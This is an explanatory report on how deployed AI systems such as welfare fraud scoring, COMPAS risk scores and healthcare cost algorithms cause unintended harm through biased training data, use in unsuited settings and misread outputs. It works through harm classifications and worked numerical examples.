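# How deployed AI systems cause harm: training data, unintended settings and misread outputs

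## What a deployed AI system is and when a harm counts as its doing

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to investigate, arrest, pay or hire. Welfare offices score claims for signs of fraud, police forces search photo databases for a suspect's face, and officials draft letters and summaries with chatbots. These systems sometimes harm people even though nobody intended it. The cause may be the data a system learned from, or its use for a purpose or population that nobody tested it for. The system may also work as intended, but the person who receives its output may misread it or trust it too much. These causes need different fixes, because better data won't help a caseworker who misunderstands a score.

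### From past cases to an output

*Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the word "infers" to separate AI from simpler software, in which people write every rule and the computer carries them out. A program that stops any claim lacking a signature is not AI in this sense, even if it treats someone badly.

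Fraud detection usually relies on supervised learning. Developers collect past cases and label each with what they take to be the right answer. For an e-mail filter, for example, the cases are messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. A training program then gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The adjusted numbers encode the pattern that certain words and senders go with spam. Nobody had to write this pattern down, and the developers may not be able to. A new message has no label, so the model applies the pattern to estimate whether the message is spam.

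The model is only one component of an AI system, as OECD's *What is AI?* explains. The system also includes the data feed, the screen that displays the output and the office routine that follows. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define the system broadly enough to include the people who operate it. This definition suits the database, a public archive of reported harms involving AI, because a sound model can still cause harm when the routine around it is bad.

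The risk score is one of the four kinds of output that matter most in government use. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes a model in Rotterdam that took in 315 pieces of information about each welfare recipient, including age, neighbourhood and caseworkers' impressions, and returned a score between 0 and 1. Between 2017 and 2021, officials ranked every recipient in the city by this score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation.

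Matching software measures how closely a face, voice or fingerprint resembles the records in a database and returns the closest ones. A match is therefore a degree of resemblance, although it can look like an identification.

A flag marks a case for attention and is often based on a score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the country's main benefits, scans the messages claimants send about their claims. The tool described in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* searches for certain words and phrases, weights them to estimate how likely a message is to be urgent, and flags the message as urgent if the result passes a chosen level.

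A language model generates text, such as a letter, a summary or an answer, by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model to make these predictions using large amounts of writing. The text usually comes without a score, and a sentence's fluency doesn't show whether it is true.

A score or a flag is at most a recommendation while a person chooses what happens next. The European Commission counts a recommendation as a decision once a deployer lets it take effect automatically.

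### Thresholds and errors

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case, because the data don't determine it. An agency with enough staff for a thousand investigations a year may set the threshold so that a thousand cases score above it.

Wherever the threshold is set, the system will misclassify some cases. A false positive is a case the system flags although it lacks the property in question, such as an honest claim marked as likely fraud. A false negative is a case that has the property but isn't flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better model or better information. Which error hurts the claimant depends on what the system is used for. In fraud detection it is the false positive, while in flagging urgent messages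 to DWP it is the false negative, because a person at risk may be left waiting for a reply.

The base rate is the share of cases in a population that truly have a property, such as the share of all claims that are fraudulent, whether or not anybody catches them. When it is low, even an accurate system can raise more false flags than true ones. Agencies do not always know the base rate. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a supervised model that DWP uses to assess the risk in requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular benefit payment. DWP told members of Parliament that it has no formal programme of random checks on these requests and so cannot give the exact proportion that are fraudulent. It estimated that such fraud lost between £0 and £60 million in 2024/25. Over three years, staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that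 the model had flagged as high-risk. Without the base rate, or a count of the honest requests that the model also flagged, that figure gives little idea of how well the model works.

### Who does what

The developer is the organisation that builds or trains a system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it, such as a caseworker, detective or border officer. The affected person is the person described by the output or subject to the decision.

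One party can hold more than one role. Rotterdam built its model with help from the consulting firm Accenture and then used it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that OpenAI builds on GPT-5 for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and a customer who acts on the chatbot's answer is both operator and affected person, with no trained employee in between.

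The AI Act uses "provider" where most people would say developer, and "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. A caseworker employed by a welfare office would not ordinarily be an operator in that sense.

### Harm, and the risk of it

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides harm from AI into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as an injury, lost income or a wrecked car, is material, so an outsider can verify it. Intangible harm includes unequal treatment and violations of rights. A single system can cause both, as the Dutch tax authority's risk model did when it wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The families' debts were tangible harm. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign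 of high risk, and that unequal treatment was intangible harm. CSET's annotators, who applied these categories to real incidents, disagreed more often about intangible harm, which is some reason to treat counts of it with more caution.

A harm that has occurred is different from the risk of one. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss. If the junction is empty, nobody is harmed or nearly harmed, but the fault could still injure someone later, and they call this a harm issue. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* draws a similar line between an "incident" and a "hazard".

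Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near-miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, that is a near-miss, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down has usually just worked as designed. By the same reasoning, a wrong fraud flag that a caseworker dismisses in a routine check is probably not a near-miss either, at least if the deployer built the check into the process.

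### The chain of harm

An AI system may be present when someone comes to harm without contributing to it. CSET therefore requires a chain of harm, a series of events leading from the system's deployment to the harmful outcome, with a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

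Hoffmann and Frase apply the test to two crashes. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall. AI helped to run the train, but the crash happened because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check, so it was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. This was an AI harm, because the car's model had trouble classifying people as pedestrians when they crossed the road outside a marked crossing, and it recognised this one late. CSET also gives two more everyday examples. The link to AI is missing when a child runs up a bill by dialling a random number on a phone that has an AI assistant, but it is present when a hiring tool uses applicants' names to recommend candidates and produces discriminatory results.

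The test is less settled than these examples suggest. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm *would* not have occurred without the AI system. Under the instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators judge only whether the harm *may* not have occurred without it, and they can answer "maybe". Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system. The OECD's definition is the widest, because it includes harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly".

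A harm that would have happened without a system might still have been avoided if the system's output had been different. Suppose a welfare office would have picked a certain claimant for a check even without its system, but might have left her alone if the system had given her a low score. CSET's wording covers both the absence of the system and a different output, so it would include this case. That seems right for finding faults, but it is a weak basis for assigning blame. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors against inferring blame from involvement, since a system can have played an important part in a harm without a proven defect or any unlawful act by its developer.

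Intended harm can also pass the test. In 2019 criminals used a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, to cheat a British firm out of €220,000. Deliberate misuse of this kind is a separate subject, as are attacks on AI systems and systems designed to do harm. Most of the 200 incidents that Hoffmann randomly sampled from the database were unintentional. Intention is a matter of degree, however. An agency that ignores complaints about a faulty system may foresee the damage without wanting it. Hoffmann treats such borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This convention is sensible for government agencies because outsiders can seldom check their motives.

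### One benefit claim, from data to stopped payment

In an invented example, a seaside town that pays housing support buys a scoring system to check claims for fraud. The software firm that sells it trained the model on 40,000 old claims from a large city, each labelled "fraud found" or "no fraud found". Carol Dunmore, who cleans hotel rooms in summer and offices in winter, applies for support. The system takes in her income, addresses and work history and returns a score of 0.97. That is above the 0.95 threshold the town set, so a red "high risk" banner appears on the caseworker's screen. The caseworker stops the payment until Carol can document her income. Her claim is honest, but this takes her five weeks, and by then she is behind with the rent.

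The firm is the developer, the town is the deployer, the caseworker is the operator and Carol is the affected person. The flag was a false positive. The harm is tangible and has occurred. If we assume nobody would have stopped her payment without the banner, the chain of harm is complete.

The trouble may have begun in the city's records. Perhaps its investigators had for years looked hardest at people with irregular pay. They would then have found most of their fraud there, however much fraud other people committed. The label recorded the fraud that investigators found, and the firm used it as a proxy, or recorded stand-in, for the fraud that took place. The model learned from those labels to give people with irregular pay higher scores, so Carol's uneven income raised hers. Training data bias is systematic error that a system picks up in this way from the data it learned from.

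Suppose instead that the records were sound. Few honest claimants in the city changed jobs twice a year, so the model was right to treat such changes as a warning sign. In a seaside town, much of the honest population changes jobs that often, so the pattern no longer fits. The town has taken the system outside its intended use, meaning the purpose, population and conditions for which the firm built and tested it. The resulting systematic error is called transfer context bias.

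Or the score may have been sound, but the caseworker misread it. The firm's manual explains that a score of 0.97 means the claim ranks as more suspicious than 97 percent of the old claims, and it recommends a phone call. The caseworker thinks the score means a 97 percent chance that Carol is lying, and stops the money. When operators regularly take an output to mean something it does not, the error is called interpretation bias.

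Carol could not tell these versions apart. In each, she receives the same score and goes five weeks without money, and the chain-of-harm test has the same result. To find the source of the harm, an auditor would have to learn how the city chose whom to investigate, run the model on a sample of the town's own claims that someone had checked for accuracy, and ask caseworkers what they think the number means. The auditor might find faults in more than one of these places.

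## How researchers classify the sources of harm

The three possible faults behind Carol Dunmore's stopped payment (training data bias, transfer context bias and interpretation bias) come from a longer list. Researchers have drawn up several such lists since the 1990s, which differ on how many sources of harm there are and where the boundaries between them lie. These differences matter because a fault's label usually suggests how to repair it and who should do so.

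### Four classifications

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) divided bias in computer systems into three categories. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the context of use. In Carol's case, the city investigators' habit of looking hardest at people with irregular pay would be preexisting bias. Emergent bias would cover both the town whose population differs from the city's and the caseworker who misreads the score, although these problems need different fixes, a different model for the town and a clearer screen for the caseworker.

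*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) separates those two faults and lists five sources in all. Two of them did not come up in Carol's case. Algorithmic focus bias comes from which parts of the data the system uses, as when a model takes in a characteristic it may not legally use. Algorithmic processing bias comes from the calculation itself, such as a smoothing step that keeps the model from fitting every odd case in a small dataset.

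Training data bias and transfer context bias are hard to tell apart, as Danks and London illustrate with a self-driving car. If the car learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh but its maker meant it for the whole United States, its mistakes elsewhere in the country come from training data bias. If someone takes a car meant for American roads to Britain, where people drive on the left, its mistakes come from transfer context bias. But if the maker had meant the car for the whole world, the same mistakes in Britain would arguably count as training data bias. The classification therefore depends on what the maker intended. A vague or broad statement of intended use can make a fault the developer's rather than the deployer's, and a narrow one can do the opposite.

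Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, followed a machine learning system from data collection to deployment and identified seven points where harm can enter:

- Historical bias: the data describe the world accurately, but a model that reproduces that world does harm.
- Representation bias: the data contain too few examples of some part of the population.
- Measurement bias: a recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the thing that matters, or a poorer one for some groups than for others.
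- Aggregation bias: a single model serves groups that differ too much to share one.
- Learning bias: a choice in training, such as making the model more compact, worsens its results on rarer cases.
- Evaluation bias: the test data do not represent the people on whom the deployer will use the system.
- Deployment bias: people use the model for a different problem from the one it was meant to solve, or act on its outputs in ways the developer did not plan for.

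Danks and London would call the first three training data bias. Suresh and Guttag justify the finer division with an invented example of two colleagues at a hospital, whose problems could both be described as "biased data" although more data solves only one of them. The first colleague builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The second builds a model to pick laboratory technicians from their résumés and finds that it rates women lower. He also adds more women to the data, but the model doesn't improve because it learned from people's ratings of past candidates, and those ratings were skewed.

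In a study that CSET published in October 2025, Hoffmann sorted harms by the mechanism that produces them instead of by the step at which the fault arose. Three of the six mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction, a decline in performance or a biased output. A failure of human oversight occurs when the people working with a system do not catch or overrule a bad output. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but in a setting that does not suit it.

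| Classification | Training data bias | Transfer context bias | Interpretation bias | What it has that the others lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Mostly preexisting | Emergent | Emergent | Categories for computer systems in general, whether or not they learn from data |
| Danks and London | Training data | Transfer context | Interpretation | Algorithmic focus as a separate source, and room for biases worth keeping |
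| Suresh and Guttag | Historical, representation, measurement | Representation if the population differs, deployment if the purpose does | Deployment | Aggregation and evaluation as separate sources |
| Hoffmann | AI failure | AI failure or integration harm | Failure of human oversight | Intentional harm, and harm from a system that works as designed |

The matches in the table are rough. Suresh and Guttag count data from Boston as unrepresentative if someone uses the model in Indianapolis, whereas Danks and London would first ask which city the developer intended it for. AI failure is the broadest category and includes faults that have nothing to do with bias in the data. One of Hoffmann's examples, an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people in Arkansas, needed corrected calculations rather than better data. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and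 so miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of people in the programme.

### Biases worth keeping

Danks and London use "bias" in an older and more neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard, rather than for something to get rid of, as this report has so far. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. In the figures they quote, women made up 7.8 percent of American aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population, which is a statistical bias. The percentages alone don't show whether either is also a moral bias, because that depends on how the imbalance came about and what a fair distribution of those jobs would be.

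Some biases therefore need no correction, and a developer may even introduce one on purpose. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that helps to allocate healthcare. If it learns from records of an unjust status quo, its predictions may match the population perfectly and help to keep the injustice in place. Its developers might instead train it on data that reflect the distribution they think ought to exist. The system would then be statistically biased in order to avoid a moral bias. Smoothing, a less contentious example, makes a model slightly less accurate on its training data so that it is more reliable on new cases.

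Under this neutral definition, someone who calls a system biased must also name the standard to explain what is wrong with it, and people with different values will name different standards. Danks and London accept this, and they leave at least one hard case open. Suppose gender helps to predict job performance only because it correlates with some unobjectionable trait that employers cannot measure. Using gender in a hiring model then looks like a moral bias, but the model would be using it only as a proxy for something an employer may legitimately consider. When a welfare office or a court uses a system, someone has to choose the standard before anybody tests it, because a test against an unstated standard can come out either way.

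### COMPAS under each classification

That is roughly what happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. It combines a questionnaire with the defendant's criminal record and returns a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) tested the scores in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people. It compared errors for the 7,214 pretrial defendants it could follow for two years, counting any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

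| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS became famous for the disparities in the second and third rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who were rearrested were more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. Northpointe responded that the tool was fair by the company's standard, predictive parity, because a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race, as the last row shows.

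Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the base rates of the two groups differ. The proof rests on an equation that holds for any group and any threshold:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to re-offend. Suppose that, in both groups, 60 percent of the people a tool flags go on to re-offend, and the tool misses 35 percent of re-offenders. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the equation gives false positive rates of about 45 and 28 percent. In the group with the higher base rate, the tool has to flag a larger share of people to find the same share of re-offenders. The same proportion of flags is wrong in both groups, so a larger share of this group is wrongly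 flagged, and those wrong flags fall on a smaller pool of people who would not have re-offended. A stricter threshold does not remove the problem. Chouldechova also found a marked gap at cut-offs higher than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low.

Hoffmann classifies COMPAS as an AI failure because its error rates were unequal. Choosing ProPublica's standard over Northpointe's is defensible, since a person can lose their freedom over a false positive. But Hoffmann describes AI failures as generally unexpected, and anyone who knew the base rates and insisted on predictive parity could have predicted this gap. Hoffmann also infers that the algorithm probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. ProPublica's comparison gives weaker support for that. It includes 1,282 people who received a higher-risk score and were not arrested again, but it compares scores with later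 arrests, not with judges' decisions.

Suresh and Guttag use COMPAS as their example of measurement bias. Models of this kind use arrests as a proxy for crime, but police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct is more likely to lead to an arrest there. ProPublica also measured re-offending by new arrests, following Northpointe's definition, so the same bias may affect both the score and ProPublica's test of it. If police missed more re-offending by white defendants, some of the white defendants counted as false positives did re-offend, and part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. Nobody can tell from arrest records alone how large that part is.

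*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found another, smaller problem with the data. An error in building the dataset had left too many re-offenders in it, which raised the overall two-year re-offending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The base rates and predictive values in the table above are therefore probably too high. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

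Suresh and Guttag treat the use of COMPAS in sentencing as a separate problem, deployment bias. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe designed the tool to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The COMPAS report given to the judge who sentenced Loomis included a warning that risk scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". The judge nevertheless cited the score among the reasons for ruling out probation. In Danks and London's terms, this looks like transfer context bias.

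Loomis's case may also have involved interpretation bias. According to the same report, a score compares a person with a group of similar offenders and does not give that person's own likelihood of re-offending, yet the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk". An expert witness added that courts did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

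The choice of label mostly affects who has to fix the problem and how. Calling the case an AI failure suggests testing, performance standards and a way for defendants to contest their scores, but retraining cannot satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's while the base rates differ. If the fault is measurement bias, the developer has to find a better record of crime than arrests, and adding more arrest records will not help. If the fault lies in how the scores are used, the courts have to act, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in part. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to set the severity of a sentence or as the deciding factor in whether a person could safely live under supervision in the community. If the fault is misreading, the remedy is a clearer report and better-informed judges.

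Of these labels, AI failure is probably the least useful, since it means only that the outputs were bad, without explaining why. The others can apply together. Danks and London made a similar point about recidivism scores in general, which they saw as open to several statistical, ethical and legal biases at different places. The chain-of-harm test is a separate matter. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and if that is true, COMPAS did not lengthen it, however misplaced its use was. The chain is complete in another case that Hoffmann mentions, where a judge admitted, after an appeal had reduced the defendant's sentence, that the score had contributed to a harsher one.

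### Counting incidents by cause

Counts of incidents by cause deserve some suspicion if one well-documented system can fit four labels. Hoffmann's sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database is random, which is an advantage over CSET's earlier set of annotated incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that 214 incidents had CSET classifications and presented the framework as an example of what annotation can do. In the random sample, AI failure contributed to 89 incidents, far more than any other mechanism. An incident can have several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200, and the remaining 111 is not the number of incidents caused by human error. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one.

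Hoffmann takes the 89 as a sign that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve. That may well be right, but the figure doesn't show how often the problem started in the data, the setting or somewhere else, because the "AI failure" category covers all of these.

The AI Incident Database's coding by main cause can't be used to count technical faults or operators' mistakes. In its *MIT* classification, which takes its categories from a catalogue of AI risks, software attributed 699 incidents to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to something else. "AI" means that the harm arose from the system's own decisions or actions, while "human" includes choosing poor training data and using a system improperly. By that definition, every version of Carol's case could count as human. But an outsider who knew only that a computer had wrongly flagged an honest claim would probably have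 attributed it to AI.

Annotators using a second scheme in the AI Incident Database, *GMF* (Goals, Methods, and Failures), separate known causes from potential ones because news reports often lack technical detail. The most common known cause, with 68 incidents, is generalization failure, roughly a failure to handle cases unlike those in training. Distributional bias, roughly a skew in what the system learned, has 39. The most common potential cause is a limited dataset, with 26 incidents, which is not among the five most common known causes. This may be because outsiders can suspect that data is limited more easily than they can confirm it. The scheme covers only technical causes, so it has no obvious category for harm caused by a caseworker misreading a sound score.

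All these counts start from press reports. Journalists favour striking events and subjects already under debate, and Hoffmann suspects that this leaves integration harm underrepresented compared with deliberate misuse. A five-week delay in one woman's housing support would rarely make the news. Even when a reporter covers such a case, the training data and the caseworker's reasoning usually stay inside the agency, so the report describes a wrong output and little about its source. An entry may also cover one event or several that a journalist combined into one story, so the number of entries is not the number of people harmed. The database also doesn't record how many systems are in use without incident, so nobody can turn the counts into a rate.

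## Errors that come from training data

Incident counts cannot show how often training data is to blame for a harm, but researchers, journalists and a few agencies have examined some systems closely enough to trace wrong outputs back to the records used to train them. Most of those records were genuine, but they described what an office had done or spent in the past, and developers used them to predict something else, such as who was cheating or who was ill.

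### Four faults in the data

Training data may accurately record an unjust world, a problem that Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, give the example of employers whose discrimination against disabled people makes it harder for those people to repay loans. A lender's records of missed payments would then be accurate, and so would a model that predicted more missed payments by disabled people. If the lender acted on that prediction, people who had already been denied jobs would be denied loans too.

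A dataset can also leave out groups of people or include too few of them. Suresh and Guttag report that in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures meant to cover images of every kind, about 45 percent of the pictures come from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. A model trained on them did much worse at recognising a bridegroom, for example, when the picture came from Pakistan or India. Training reduces the total error across the dataset, and errors on a group that supplies one picture in a hundred add little to that total. Unequal error rates in face matching may have the same cause. The problem can occur even when the sample is perfectly representative. If pregnant people make up 5 percent of a medical dataset, the model has less data to learn from about them than about everyone else.

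Even when the data covers everybody, a recorded quantity can be a bad proxy for the one that matters. The problem can be in an input. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood and is not equally accurate for all racial groups. More often the problem is in the label the model is trained to predict, as when arrests stand in for crime in COMPAS. The model then learns whatever determined the label, including where officials chose to look for crime.

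One model may serve groups for which the same input means different things. Suresh and Guttag describe research in which general-purpose language tools misread the Twitter posts of young people involved with gangs in Chicago, because certain emojis and hashtags had local meanings and some phrases that looked like threats were lyrics by a local rapper. This error, called aggregation bias, is strictly a fault in the choice of model, but from outside it looks like bad data. Among welfare claimants, for example, irregular pay might be associated with undeclared work for office staff but not for hotel cleaners. A model too simple to combine pay with occupation would give both groups higher risk scores for irregular pay.

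A developer who finds that a model does worse for one group can tell these faults apart with a series of tests. If adding more records of the same kind reduces the errors, the group was missing from the data. If it doesn't, the developer can check a sample of the labels against careful new investigations. If the labels are correct, the developer can fit a separate model for each group and see whether that helps. These tests won't detect historical bias, because the predictions are right, and the developer still has to decide whether to act on them.

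### Two districts with the same amount of fraud

Suppose a welfare office serves two districts, Northside and Southside. Each has 10,000 households, 200 of which are committing fraud. The office checks a random 30 percent of households in Northside and a random 10 percent in Southside. If every check is accurate, inspectors find about 60 cases in Northside and 20 in Southside.

A developer now labels every household by whether the office's records contain a fraud finding. Unchecked households have no finding, so they get the label "no fraud", including 140 fraudulent ones in Northside and 180 in Southside. The recorded rate is 0.6 percent in Northside and 0.2 percent in Southside, although the true rate is 2 percent in both. A model trained on these labels will rate Northside as three times as risky as Southside. Testing the model on records held back from training would not expose the mistake,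 because those records have the same gap.

Comparing the number of cases with the number of checks would expose the error. One district had 60 cases in 3,000 checks and the other had 20 in 1,000, so the rate in both was 2 percent, and a model trained only on households that inspectors had checked would show no difference between the districts. This works only because the checks were random. If inspectors had picked households they found suspicious, the results would partly reflect their suspicions, even after dividing by the number of checks.

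The ranking also affects next year's data. The office has 4,000 checks to allocate. If it divides them in proportion to recorded fraud, it will send 3,000 to Northside and 1,000 to Southside, find 60 and 20 cases again, and conclude that the model was right. The original imbalance never corrects itself. If the office goes further and moves checks towards the riskier district, the gap grows:

| Checks (Northside / Southside) | Fraud found | Share of honest households checked |
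|---|---|---|
| 3,000 / 1,000 | 60 / 20 | 30% / 10% |
| 3,500 / 500 | 70 / 10 | 35% / 5% |
| 4,000 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 40% / 0% |

This is a feedback loop because the model's output shapes the data that will later train or test it. Suresh and Guttag mention a similar loop among factory workers, where the most closely monitored site records the most errors and so is monitored even more. In the welfare example, the office finds 80 cases however it divides the checks, so checking more honest people in Northside does not increase the total. Once checks in Southside stop, none of the 200 cases there appear in the records.

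### Health costs as a proxy for illness

The best-known real example of a bad proxy comes from American healthcare. Health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and because places are scarce, many use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that was in wide use. Outsiders can usually study such products only indirectly, but these researchers had data on a live algorithm and on the health of the patients it scored. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

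The algorithm predicted patients' health care costs rather than how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm therefore gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also simulated a different target based on health measures such as the number of active chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 84 percent, according to Healthcare Dive.

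The spending figures were accurate, and the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The harm came from unequal past access to care combined with the use of cost as a poor proxy for need. Checking the predictions against actual costs could not reveal either problem. The size of the effect in other settings is less certain. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the 84 percent figure comes from a simulation. But by industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year, so even a much smaller effect would matter.

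A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tests a way to catch such a problem earlier, by comparing possible targets before anyone builds the full model. On health insurance claims, the method compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and identified the least biased target using only 1,024 records, 3 percent of those available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same healthcare case and examines which risk factors a model should include when its target is biased. Including more information can do harm. Distance from a clinic, for example, could help a model predict low spending, and the model would then lower the scores of people who need care and cannot reach it.

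### The Dutch childcare model and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

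This was training data bias if the model had learned from past investigations to treat a second nationality as a sign of risk. If officials chose nationality as an input, the problem was closer to what Danks and London call algorithmic focus bias. Better records might correct training data bias, while algorithmic focus bias might call for removing inputs such as nationality.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should look into. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to carry out fewer of them and find wrongdoing in a higher share. Investigations are intrusive, since officials can demand applicants' bank records and visit their homes. The developers left out gender, nationality and age and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postal codes. The model used 15 pieces of information,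 including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The developers of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which introduced two faults. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. The data therefore left out most people whom nobody had suspected. The second fault was the label, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

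The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model did not use nationality, but it still treated the two groups differently, flagging 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. However, 40 percent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 percent of those on non-Dutch applicants.

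These measures conflict because the base rates differ, as Chouldechova proved. Judging by the figures, investigators considered about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating, and 47 percent of the Dutch. Nobody can tell how much of that difference was real and how much came from the investigators. The city had to pick a standard, and it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across the groups.

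The developers reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migrant background and suspicion, and the change seemed to have worked before the pilot. The city then used the resulting model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

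| Who faced more wrong flags | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western nationals, nearly twofold | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men still |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The training data probably explain the excess, because a threshold suited to a group in which half the cases are suspicious will flag too many people in a group where few are. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since there were so few applications in each group.

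The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Smart Check's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still includes claims from before the pilot, such as the claim that the model judged applications better than a staff member could.

### The British benefit models

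The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to screen requests for benefit advances since 2021–22. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. The model may therefore have learned partly from staff's past suspicions. DWP heavily redacted an early fairness analysis, and Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that readers could not tell which age groups the model was more likely to wrongly flag.

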